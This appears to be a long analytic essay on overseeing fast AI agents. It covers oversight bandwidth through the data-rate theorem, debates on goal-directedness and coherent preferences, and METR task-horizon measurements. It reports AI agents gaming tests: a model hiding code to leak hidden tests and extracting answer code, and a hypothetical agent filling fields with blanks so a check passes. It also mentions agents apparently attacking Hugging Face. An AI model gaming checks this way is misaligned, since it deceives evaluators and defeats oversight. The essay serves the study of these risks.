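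The square-root rule also applies only where errors can offset each other. An overestimate of one order can balance an underestimate of another, but one patient's wrong address can't correct another's. If agents get 1 percent of records wrong at random, 60,000 conversions leave about 600 wrong records. The number of wrong records grows in proportion to the number converted, whether the errors are random or systematic.

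### How much information correction needs

In practice, an error often makes later errors worse, as when developers build more and more software on a faulty function. The discussion so far has left this out and treated each error as only adding to the total. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, has an exact result for unstable systems, in which a deviation grows unless something pushes back. A broom balanced on someone's palm is one example.

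In the simplest case, one number *x* measures how far the system is from where it should be, and at each step

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *λx*ₖ + *u*ₖ + *v*ₖ

where *u* is the controller's correction, *v* is a random disturbance, and *λ* is the factor by which the deviation grows on its own. If *λ* is 2, the deviation doubles at every step.

Suppose the controller knows only that *x* lies within some interval. When *λ* is 2, the interval doubles in width at each step. One bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can tell the controller which half contains *x*, which halves the width again. More generally, *R* bits can identify one of 2ᴿ parts, so they can offset the interval's growth only if 2ᴿ is greater than |*λ*|. The minimum rate is therefore log₂|*λ*| bits per step.

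This is the data-rate theorem. When several deviations grow at once, the minimum is the sum of log₂|*λ*| over all of them, where *λ* is a deviation's growth factor per step, called an unstable eigenvalue of the system. With growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.9, for instance, the controller needs about 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 bits per step. The last deviation adds nothing because it shrinks without correction. Below the minimum, no method of coding the information or choosing the corrections can stabilise the system.

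Control theorists proved the theorem under increasingly realistic conditions. Tatikonda and Mitter assumed disturbances of limited size. In *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*, Nair and Evans (2005) allowed disturbances of any size. In *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels*, Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) extended the theorem to connections whose capacity varies unpredictably.

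That extension shows why a good average rate may not be enough. Suppose some messages get lost, but each one that arrives carries unlimited information. If the deviation doubles at each step, the controller can keep the average squared deviation bounded only if fewer than one message in four is lost. If messages are instead lost in whole blocks of eight steps, fewer than one block in 65,536 can be lost, because the deviation grows 256-fold during each gap. By analogy, a reviewer who works intensively by day and sleeps at night may do worse than a less thorough one who is always available.

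The theorem's requirement is in bits per step, so faster steps require more bits per second. If the deviation doubles with each action, 50 actions an hour require 50 bits an hour, and 60,000 actions an hour require 60,000. A reviewer who can only approve or reject supplies at most one bit per verdict, or 60 bits an hour at 60 verdicts an hour. She supplies less if her verdicts are predictable. If she approves 95 percent of actions, each verdict supplies about 0.29 bits on average.

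Doubling with every action is an extreme assumption, though. At one bit per verdict, the reviewer could in principle keep up as long as deviations grew by less than about 0.07 percent per action, which is equivalent to doubling less than about once a minute. The required rate also increases only if the deviation grows faster. For example, a vaccine fridge doesn't warm up faster when an agent reads its thermometer a thousand times as often.

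### Ten bits a second

Sixty thousand bits an hour is about 17 bits a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act, perceive and remember more slowly than that, at about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries only about one bit, because the letters before it make it easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

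They found similar rates in tasks that hardly depend on quick fingers. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds beforehand. Identifying one of its roughly 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in around 12 bits a second. The record holder at memorising binary digits took in about 5 bits a second.

However, the estimates vary widely. The same survey of tasks gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading English, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The figure for listening to English is only about 13, probably in part because the underlying studies treat the predictability of language differently. If an agent system requires its supervisor to process 17 bits a second, it would be too fast for a person at 10 but manageable for one at 39, so the estimate doesn't show whether a person could supervise such a system.

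Zheng and Meister answer several objections to their estimate. They point out that people with photographic memory would win every memory contest, yet the champions are no faster than the estimate implies. They also note that vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, even though a glance seems to take in a whole scene. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate. But he accepted the argument for conscious tasks, and reviewing an agent's work is mostly conscious.

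*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the number measures only how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. For example, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard they press it. It therefore doesn't indicate how important a decision is or how much knowledge went into it. A surgeon with twenty years of training who reads a scan and decides against an operation may convey a single bit.

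For reviewers, the tighter limit is usually the form of the feedback. Sixty approve-or-reject verdicts an hour supply at most 60 bits, while a reviewer writing instructions at the typist's 10 bits a second could supply up to 36,000 bits an hour. If deviations grew by 10 percent with each action, the group of agents would need about 8,250 bits of correction an hour, so in principle she could keep up by typing, though not by approving and rejecting. But she would also have to work out what to type, which takes most of a reviewer's time.

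*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed system of controls for companies that use agents, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar argument. It relies on cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. The paper argues that agents can behave in more ways as companies add agents and tools, while a person's capacity stays fixed, so unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". It proposes giving supervisors tools that multiply what they can handle and restricting what agents can do.

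This seems too strong as a general claim. A reviewer has to match only the variation that affects the outcome, and many differences between agents' runs have no effect on it. If 75 agents convert the same records in 75 different orders, she can ignore the order.

### Errors that shrink by themselves

Under the data-rate theorem, a deviation with a growth factor below 1 requires no outside information. Suppose an agent finds and removes a tenth of its remaining error at each step, so that *λ* is 0.9. New errors keep arriving, but with the same *b* and *s* as before, the systematic error levels off at 10*b* and the random error at about 2.3*s*. Without self-correction, they would reach 60,000*b* and 245*s* within the hour.

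These gains come from self-correction, which takes more than retaining a goal. An agent may pursue the same goal all day and never notice that its conversion script drops a field. Its errors then accumulate as in the earlier model, where *λ* is 1, or compound if later work builds on them. To bring *λ* below 1, the agent has to detect the gap between its results and its goal and close some of it. Coherent preferences aren't enough either, since an agent may rank all possible outcomes perfectly and still misjudge which one it has produced.

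Even strong self-correction only moves the work towards the target the agent is using. If the agent believes that previous addresses are optional, it will correct its other mistakes and still leave them out. People have to supply the right target, but they may need to do so only at the start and whenever the aim changes. This could save a great deal of supervision when the agent is fast, because the amount of information people have to supply would depend much more on how often the principal's wishes change than on how many actions the agent takes.

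### Where the analogy fails

Agents are not linear systems, and nobody has measured the growth factor *λ* for one on a realistic project. In a linear system, a deviation of any size grows or shrinks by the same factor, so a method that handles small errors also handles large ones. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding a nonlinear system near one point and stabilising it from any starting point are fundamentally different problems. Likewise, an agent that reliably fixes its typing errors may not recover from misunderstanding the whole assignment.

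The classical theorem also assumes that the state has already been measured, and considers only limits on how much of that information reaches the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) extends the requirement to the measurement itself. For agents, measurement is often the hard part. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and sending them instructions faster would not have helped until it knew.

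*Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) distinguishes three rates that are easy to confuse: how much information a channel can carry, how much of it bears on the receiver's next action, and how fast uncertainty grows. A dashboard may show a supervisor millions of bits a second, but she may use only three of them. Similarly, the number of tokens an agent writes doesn't measure how quickly it goes wrong. The paper proposes a general inequality between information and growing uncertainty, but calls it a conjectural template. Applying the theorem to office work requires at least as much caution.

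A stable system can still perform poorly, because stability means only that deviations stay within some bound, which may be much too wide for a hospital. Even when the average deviation is small, one deleted database can ruin a project, and later correction can't restore the data without a backup.

Other differences favour the supervisor. The controller in the equation can offset a deviation but can't change *λ*, the factor by which the deviation grows. People, however, can often pause an agent, and the instruction to stop takes only one bit. A single message can also correct thousands of mistaken actions if they share a cause. If all 60,000 converted records lack previous addresses, the reviewer can see the problem in the first one she opens, and one sentence to the agents can prevent it in the next 60,000. Systematic error grows fastest between corrections, but it may also take the least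 information to fix if someone recognises it as an error.

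## Does long, unsupervised work require consistent goals?

If a fast agent can find and fix its own errors, people mainly have to give it the right target. Some researchers argue that such an agent will also behave as though it has a goal of its own, because otherwise it could not get through a long task. The strongest version of the case has five steps:

1. Long tasks run into obstacles that nobody planned for.
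2. After each obstacle, something has to steer the work back towards the intended result.
3. The faster an agent works, the less of this steering people can do from outside.
4. Developers who want agents to finish long tasks will therefore select agents that steer themselves.
5. An agent that steers itself towards a result despite all sorts of obstacles behaves as if it wants that result.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, defends the claims about obstacles and wanting in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace makes a claim similar to the one about selection, arguing that developers have an incentive to repair agents whose preferences conflict. Neither discusses speed. The third step follows from arithmetic, since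 one reviewer sees a smaller share of the output as it grows.

### Wanting, in a behavioural sense

Soares observed that the AI systems of 2023 were poor at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and also showed little sign of wanting anything. He thinks these are more or less the same fact. By his definition, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. People might start saying that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

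An agent that switches to a new goal after each obstacle won't reliably reach its original one. Suppose a project has 100 obstacles, and an agent has a 99 percent probability of returning to its original goal after each, independently of the others. It will finish as intended only 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A second agent, with a probability of 99.9 percent, will do so 90 percent of the time. The two would look almost the same on a task with one obstacle, but a developer who tested them on long tasks would strongly favour the second.

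Soares calls his point almost tautological, which makes it hard to deny but limits what it can prove. If wanting a result just means getting round obstacles to it, the fifth step only renames what developers have already selected. How far the wanting extends is more important. A chess program meets the definition to some degree, because it steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, but it pursues nothing outside the game. An agent could likewise be very persistent in converting a hospital's records and do nothing once it had finished.

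An ordinary program outside the language model could also do the steering. It could keep the goal in a file, show it to the model after every step and prompt the model for the next one. Together, the program and the model would behave as if they wanted to achieve the goal, but people could change that goal by editing the file.

A persistent agent may also pursue the wrong goal. Soares argues that an agent's actual goal is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended. His example is that human evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but produced people who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and who later invented birth control. Similarly, an agent trained on migrations that pass an automatic test might end up trying to pass the test rather than migrate the data correctly. If previous addresses went missing, it might fill the field with blanks so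 that the test passed.

The step about developers is a prediction about what people will choose to build. A reviewer of Soares's post points out that developers could keep humans involved and not build agents that pursue long tasks alone, though there are economic pressures to build them. The company that He and colleagues studied let some changes through without human review, so those pressures seem to have prevailed there. The reviewer also suggests that an agent could want to finish its task but want even more to act with integrity, as many people do.

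### What coherent preferences are

The argument so far is for an agent that keeps working toward one result. A more ambitious version is that a capable agent will have preference coherence, meaning that all its preferences fit together. Its proponents usually cite a theorem from the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

The theorem applies to preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. A certain outcome is a lottery with only one possible result. The theorem has four conditions, or axioms. Two are transitivity and completeness, which lets an agent be indifferent between two lotteries but not unable to compare them. The other two are:

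- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A when both come with the same chance of ending up with some third option instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if someone can assign a number, called a utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

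*p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

For example, suppose finishing the hospital's migration on time has a utility of 1 and failing has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a guaranteed one-month delay and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of finishing on time and a 20 percent chance of failing, then the delay has a utility of 0.8. To be coherent, the agent must prefer the guaranteed delay to a gamble with a 70 percent chance of finishing on time and a 30 percent chance of failing.

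People often violate these axioms, most famously in the Allais paradox. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11*u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*($5 million), and the second implies the opposite, so no set of utilities can produce both choices. People who choose this way can still carry out long projects, such as managing a building site.

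### A money pump with three options

The usual argument for coherent preferences is that an agent without them will lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent is choosing a company to host the hospital's new database. It prefers company A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is faster, and C to A because C has better support. It will pay a $1 fee to switch to a company it prefers.

| Switch | Fee | Total paid |
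|---|---|---|
| From C to B | $1 | $1 |
| From B to A | $1 | $2 |
| From A to C | $1 | $3 |

The agent is back with company C and has lost $3. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone can repeat the same three offers and take another $3. A person who switched once a week would lose $52 a year, and a colleague would probably notice. An agent that switched once a second would lose $3,600 an hour. Even if nobody tries to exploit it, an agent that keeps rewriting a program to switch among three designs wastes time and computing power on each rewrite.

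The argument assumes that the agent accepts each offer without considering where the series will lead. It also doesn't show that the agent would want to change. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell on incomplete preferences, notes that a short-sighted agent gets what it prefers at every switch and may not care that it is losing money overall. The pressure to change would come from someone who did care, such as the developer whose money is being lost.

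### Migrating a database without complete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem proves the claim, made by many writers on AI safety, that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk losing resources for nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms to utilities, not to losses. Money pumps do involve losses, but they rest on assumptions about how the agent chooses. The example with three hosts shows only that going round in a circle wastes resources.

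Thornley mainly disputes the claim that rationality requires complete preferences. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also holds that it doesn't. An agent with incomplete preferences has a gap between some options, which is different from indifference. In one of Thornley's examples, someone has no preference between a career as an accountant and one as a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar of salary as an accountant would make her prefer accounting, but if she has a gap, she may still have no preference.

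An agent migrating a database could have a similar gap in its preferences between two designs. Design A searches records in one second, but an auditor needs two days to reconstruct a patient's history. Design B takes three seconds to search, but the auditor needs only ten minutes. The agent prefers faster searches and easier audits, but has no rule for how much of one to give up for the other.

Suppose the agent starts building A and then switches to B, but the tool that splits up the records for B fails on some of them. The agent can repair the tool or go back to A. Because the agent has given up the faster server, A would now take one and a half seconds to search. The agent has no preference between B and this slower version of A. If it chose arbitrarily, it might end up with a worse design than the one it started with.

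The agent can avoid this by following Thornley's proposed rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. The slower version of A is worse than the original A, so the agent repairs the tool and continues with B. It doesn't have to decide whether A or B is better.

The same rule stops the agent from going in circles, as long as the agent counts the time its own work takes. If each switch takes three hours, moving from A to B and back would leave it with A and six wasted hours. That is worse than keeping A from the start, an option it turned down, so the rule doesn't allow it to switch back.

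Meanwhile, the agent notices that its converted records lack previous addresses. It checks the contract, which requires every field, corrects its script and converts those records again. It then finishes the migration as the hospital intended. To do this, it needs a stable aim, a way to find its errors and a record of the options it has turned down, but not a complete set of preferences.

The rule doesn't remove all waste. If the agent has no preference among ten designs, it could switch nine times and lose 27 hours before running out of new ones. It could avoid this by switching only to designs it strictly prefers, but then it might miss an improvement it could reach only through a design it doesn't prefer.

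### Would the agent fill in its missing preferences?

*Why Not Subagents?* gives a different reason to expect complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps can often do better by filling them in. They compare such an agent to two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza and can each veto any exchange. Leaving out the best and worst toppings, which they agree about, these are the utilities:

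| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair, they have a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other toppings. They may therefore be stuck with mushroom, even though they could have reached pepperoni by trading first for anchovy and then for pepperoni.

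They could agree in advance that John will sometimes accept anchovy in place of mushroom and David will sometimes accept pepperoni in place of anchovy. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni, and each pizza that changes is worth one point more to both of them. When both give up their vetoes in this way, the pair behaves as if it ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps like these are unstable, because an agent or its designer has a reason to remove them, or its training favors removing them.

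In the comments, Thornley replies that David and John get stuck only because they consider one exchange at a time. He proposes the Caprice Rule, under which an agent compares whole sequences of exchanges. The agent rejects any sequence if another is at least as good by all of the agent's standards and better by at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Under this rule, David and John would see that accepting anchovy first could get them pepperoni, and would not settle for mushroom.

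An agent that can see the whole sequence can therefore avoid the loss without completing its preferences. If it can't see the whole sequence, it doesn't know it has lost anything, so it has no reason to change. A far-sighted designer could still complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but Thornley points out that a designer could also leave them incomplete. He hopes to use incomplete preferences to build agents that accept being shut down.

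Wentworth answers that agents rarely know which exchanges they will be offered. Thornley extends his rule to these cases by having the agent treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow. If B has a 50 percent chance of leading to an improved version of A, the agent compares A with that gamble.

How to make this comparison is still in dispute. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* considers cases in which two reasonable principles conflict. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two sealed envelopes contains a contract for design A and which contains one for design B, and someone adds a dollar to the left envelope. Both envelopes have the same chances of containing each design, so the dollar seems a good reason to take the left one. But however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the envelopes' actual contents, so it might seem free to take either. The paper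 argues for taking the dollar, which an agent could do without ranking A against B.

Thornley's side also has some formal support. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid every plan that is strictly worse than another available one, even under uncertainty. The agent compares whole plans using a version of Bradley's choice rule and doesn't choose any that is worse than an acceptable plan it passed over earlier. Its preferences can be incomplete, but they can't contain a cycle that includes a strict preference, like the one among the three hosting companies.

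Petersen also argues that such an agent generally wouldn't fill in the gaps in its preferences as it made more choices, provided it could foresee the possible choices. If it couldn't, the amount it filled in would depend on whether new options appeared, and would have a permanent limit. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule just moves all the filling in to the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

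The objection is hard to dismiss for a single migration, because an agent that chose B arbitrarily behaves just like one that prefers B. Over a hundred migrations, the difference could show. An agent that chose at random would pick each design about half the time, even after a slight improvement to B. An agent with complete preferences that was originally indifferent between the designs would choose B every time after that improvement.

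### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Even a perfectly coherent agent may not behave as though it has a goal in any ordinary sense. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. If a utility function assigns 1 to exactly the twitches the robot makes in each situation and 0 to everything else, the robot maximises expected utility perfectly.

The same method works for any behaviour, including that of the agent that paid $3 to return to its original hosting company. Perhaps it wanted to try all three companies. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to visit Paris. So fitting a utility function to an agent's behaviour doesn't show that the agent will finish a project or that it is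 dangerous.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's point but argues that an agent will seem goal-directed to anyone who has good reason to model it as maximising expected utility. This seems right. The twitching robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because nobody could write it down without already knowing every twitch.

Grace also argues that coherence can make some behaviour much more likely even if it doesn't rule anything out, and that coherence depends on an agent's actual preferences as well as its behaviour. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the owner will use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 would have bought.

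If the assistant actually wants its owner to have more money and a better membership, it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards, even though an observer could invent a utility function that explains all three purchases. It has a reason to change if it can notice the waste, and its developer has a reason to change it. Grace also expects competition to favour coherent agents, though she has thought less about that.

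She also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones will more likely settle on twelve than develop an unrelated desire. Once its values are consistent, it wastes less and so has more effect on the world. A company that keeps rotating among three chief executives with different plans wastes effort much as an inconsistent agent does, even if none of them is trying to undermine the others.

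Grace presents these as plausible guesses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Over hundreds of thousands of years, it has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent. The argument also may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, only tendencies to act in certain ways. Her answer to Shah still seems persuasive, because his twitching robot is possible but very unlikely to result from training agents to finish projects.

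### What selection for long tasks would produce

One premise is that long tasks run into obstacles, and another is that something must steer the work back on course. Together they support the claim that an agent needs to keep its goal and correct its mistakes. The hospital's agent had to keep its goal to recognise that the missing addresses mattered, and it had to correct its mistakes to find and restore them. Neither premise requires the agent to rank designs A and B.

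The premise that people can do less steering as agents speed up shows only that something else must do more, which could be the agent's self-correction or automated checks. If developers select agents that steer themselves, they are selecting for goal retention and self-correction. They select for preference coherence only where incoherence worsens a result they measure. The last premise, that such an agent behaves as if it wants a result, means that the agent retains its goal and corrects itself enough to get around obstacles. The result it pursues may still be the wrong one.

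Selecting agents for these two properties would probably remove many cyclic preferences as well. An agent that acts on cyclic preferences wastes time and money each time it repeats the cycle, and a long task lets it do so many times. It is less clear that selection would remove gaps in preferences.

Thornley's exchange with Wentworth includes a useful calculation. Suppose a developer tests a short-sighted agent on tasks that begin with a choice between designs A and B. In half of the tasks, an agent that chooses B can later exchange it for an improved A. In the other half, an agent that chooses A can later exchange it for an improved B. The agent chooses A with probability *p* and always accepts the later exchange. It ends up with the unimproved version of a design that it could have had in improved form with probability

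0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5

Training the agent always to choose A, or always to choose B, does not change this result. But if the first kind of task makes up 60 percent of the total, always choosing B reduces the probability to 40 percent, so the developer has some reason to train a preference for B. To reduce it further, the agent has to look ahead, and an agent that looks ahead can avoid these losses without complete preferences.

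Actual training tasks are unlikely to be so evenly balanced, and developers often score an agent's work with a single number. A score that combines search speed and ease of audit sets how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and training on it would tend to teach the agent to make the same trade-off. Thornley concedes that training may make complete preferences hard to avoid. Selecting agents for long tasks therefore probably makes their preferences somewhat coherent, mostly about the trade-offs that developers score.

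An agent could learn to weigh search speed against audit time very consistently and still have gaps or conflicts among preferences that no test covered. The "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent systems tend to behave less coherently, also suggests that selection might not make agents more consistent even on the tasks it rewards.

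## How consistent are today's agents over long tasks?

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. If its errors are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. This is why a 99 percent chance at each of 100 obstacles came to only 37 percent overall. Small improvements per step make much longer tasks possible:

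| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

An agent can also get further by repairing its errors. If it makes a mistake on one step in 100 but fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm, it gets as far as an agent that makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and fixes none.

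### A half-life for agents

The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks come from METR. It gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its success rate on the curve is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length is in human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily run for two hours.

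The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of the curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Its probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. To Ord, this suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

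People seemed to do better. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of those that took 12 hours. With a constant chance of failure, they would have completed less than 1 percent of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but that is the figure for six-hour tasks.) This may be because people are better at fixing their earlier mistakes. But the data also pool people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant chance of failure, because the more able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

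### Testing the half-life

If the half-life model is right, an agent's 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times its 50 percent horizon. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper. Those for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, which quotes METR.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
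| Half-life model | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

All three ratios are too low. Ord considered 0.25 close enough, given the noise in the data, but 0.18 is harder to explain by noise. These are METR's original estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates for 14 of its 33 models using a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier margins of error.

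The newest model with usable figures is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) reports that its 50 percent horizon is at least 16 hours and its 80 percent horizon is about four hours, so the ratio of the second to the first is at most 0.25.

In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the assumption that the chance of failure is constant, crediting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve with a second number, *k*, that describes how the risk changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the risk per minute is constant; if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the risk rises. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80 percent horizon would be 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon, which is roughly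 what METR measured for GPT-5.

A failure risk that appears to fall over time can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. It therefore doesn't prove that agents become steadier the longer they work, which would be good news for unsupervised work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, and its risk never changes during a task. It would complete most short tasks of both kinds, but most of the long tasks it completed would be of the easier kind. Its 50 percent horizon would be 97 minutes and its 80 percent horizon about 20 minutes, almost the same as o3's.

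METR's description of its results fits a mixture of tasks with different success rates. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3 percent of tasks. METR's 50 percent figure therefore describes the collection of tasks much better than it describes any single task. If the hospital's migration is a task the agent always fails, running the agent again won't help.

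### What a second attempt can show

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves alone can't show whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, and proposes using repeated attempts instead. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a comparable two-hour task. If the risk rises during a task, the agent is more likely to fail in the second hour of the long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so succeeding twice on the short task is more likely. If the risk falls, succeeding once on the long task is more likely.

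By the same reasoning, if risk is constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts should be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the ordinary horizon was on average only about 2.3 to 2.4 times this length. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the risk rises as a task goes on.

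Zhao's own estimates are more cautious. No model in METR's data showed clear evidence of a falling risk. Comparisons between attempts run at different times gave evidence against a constant or falling risk for the five strongest models in METR's original data, and for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test this way in the newer data. But when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed with actual people, and compared all attempts regardless of when they ran, none of the ten strong models showed clear evidence of a rising risk.

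The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the results would look the same as if agents got worse during a task. Zhao notes that distinguishing the two explanations would require giving agents the same task at several lengths. He is the sole author and used AI tools for much of the mathematics, though he says he checked it himself. For now, Ord's claim that agents become steadier has lost most of its support, but the opposite claim is far from established.

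The disagreement matters most for high reliability. At a success rate of 99 percent, the half-life model would give GPT-5 a horizon of about two minutes, but a curve with *k* = 0.6 would give it about seven seconds. Ord calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report them, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and any broken tasks would affect the results more.

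### Horizons above 16 hours

Even the 50 percent figures have become hard to measure. METR needs some tasks that an agent can't do, and it has nearly run out of them for the strongest agents. It estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks, which rules out a precise figure for Mythos Preview.

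Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. An agent that cheats in this way may be consistently pursuing the goal of passing the test, and it would get better at this with a longer horizon.

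METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam compares the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their own research work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

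Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR's contractors had the context of a new hire, so a task that takes them two hours might take an expert who knows the project 20 minutes. Still, a company that used the benchmark horizon to decide how long an agent could work unsupervised would probably leave it alone for far too long.

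### Does an agent fail the same way twice?

A success rate doesn't show what kind of error an agent makes. When GPT-5 fails the same task on every attempt, it may be making the same mistake each time or a new one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used a standard result from statistics, which holds when the correct answer itself contains no noise:

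Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias (systematic error) is how far an agent's average answer is from the right one, and variance (random error) is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which ranges from 0 to 1.

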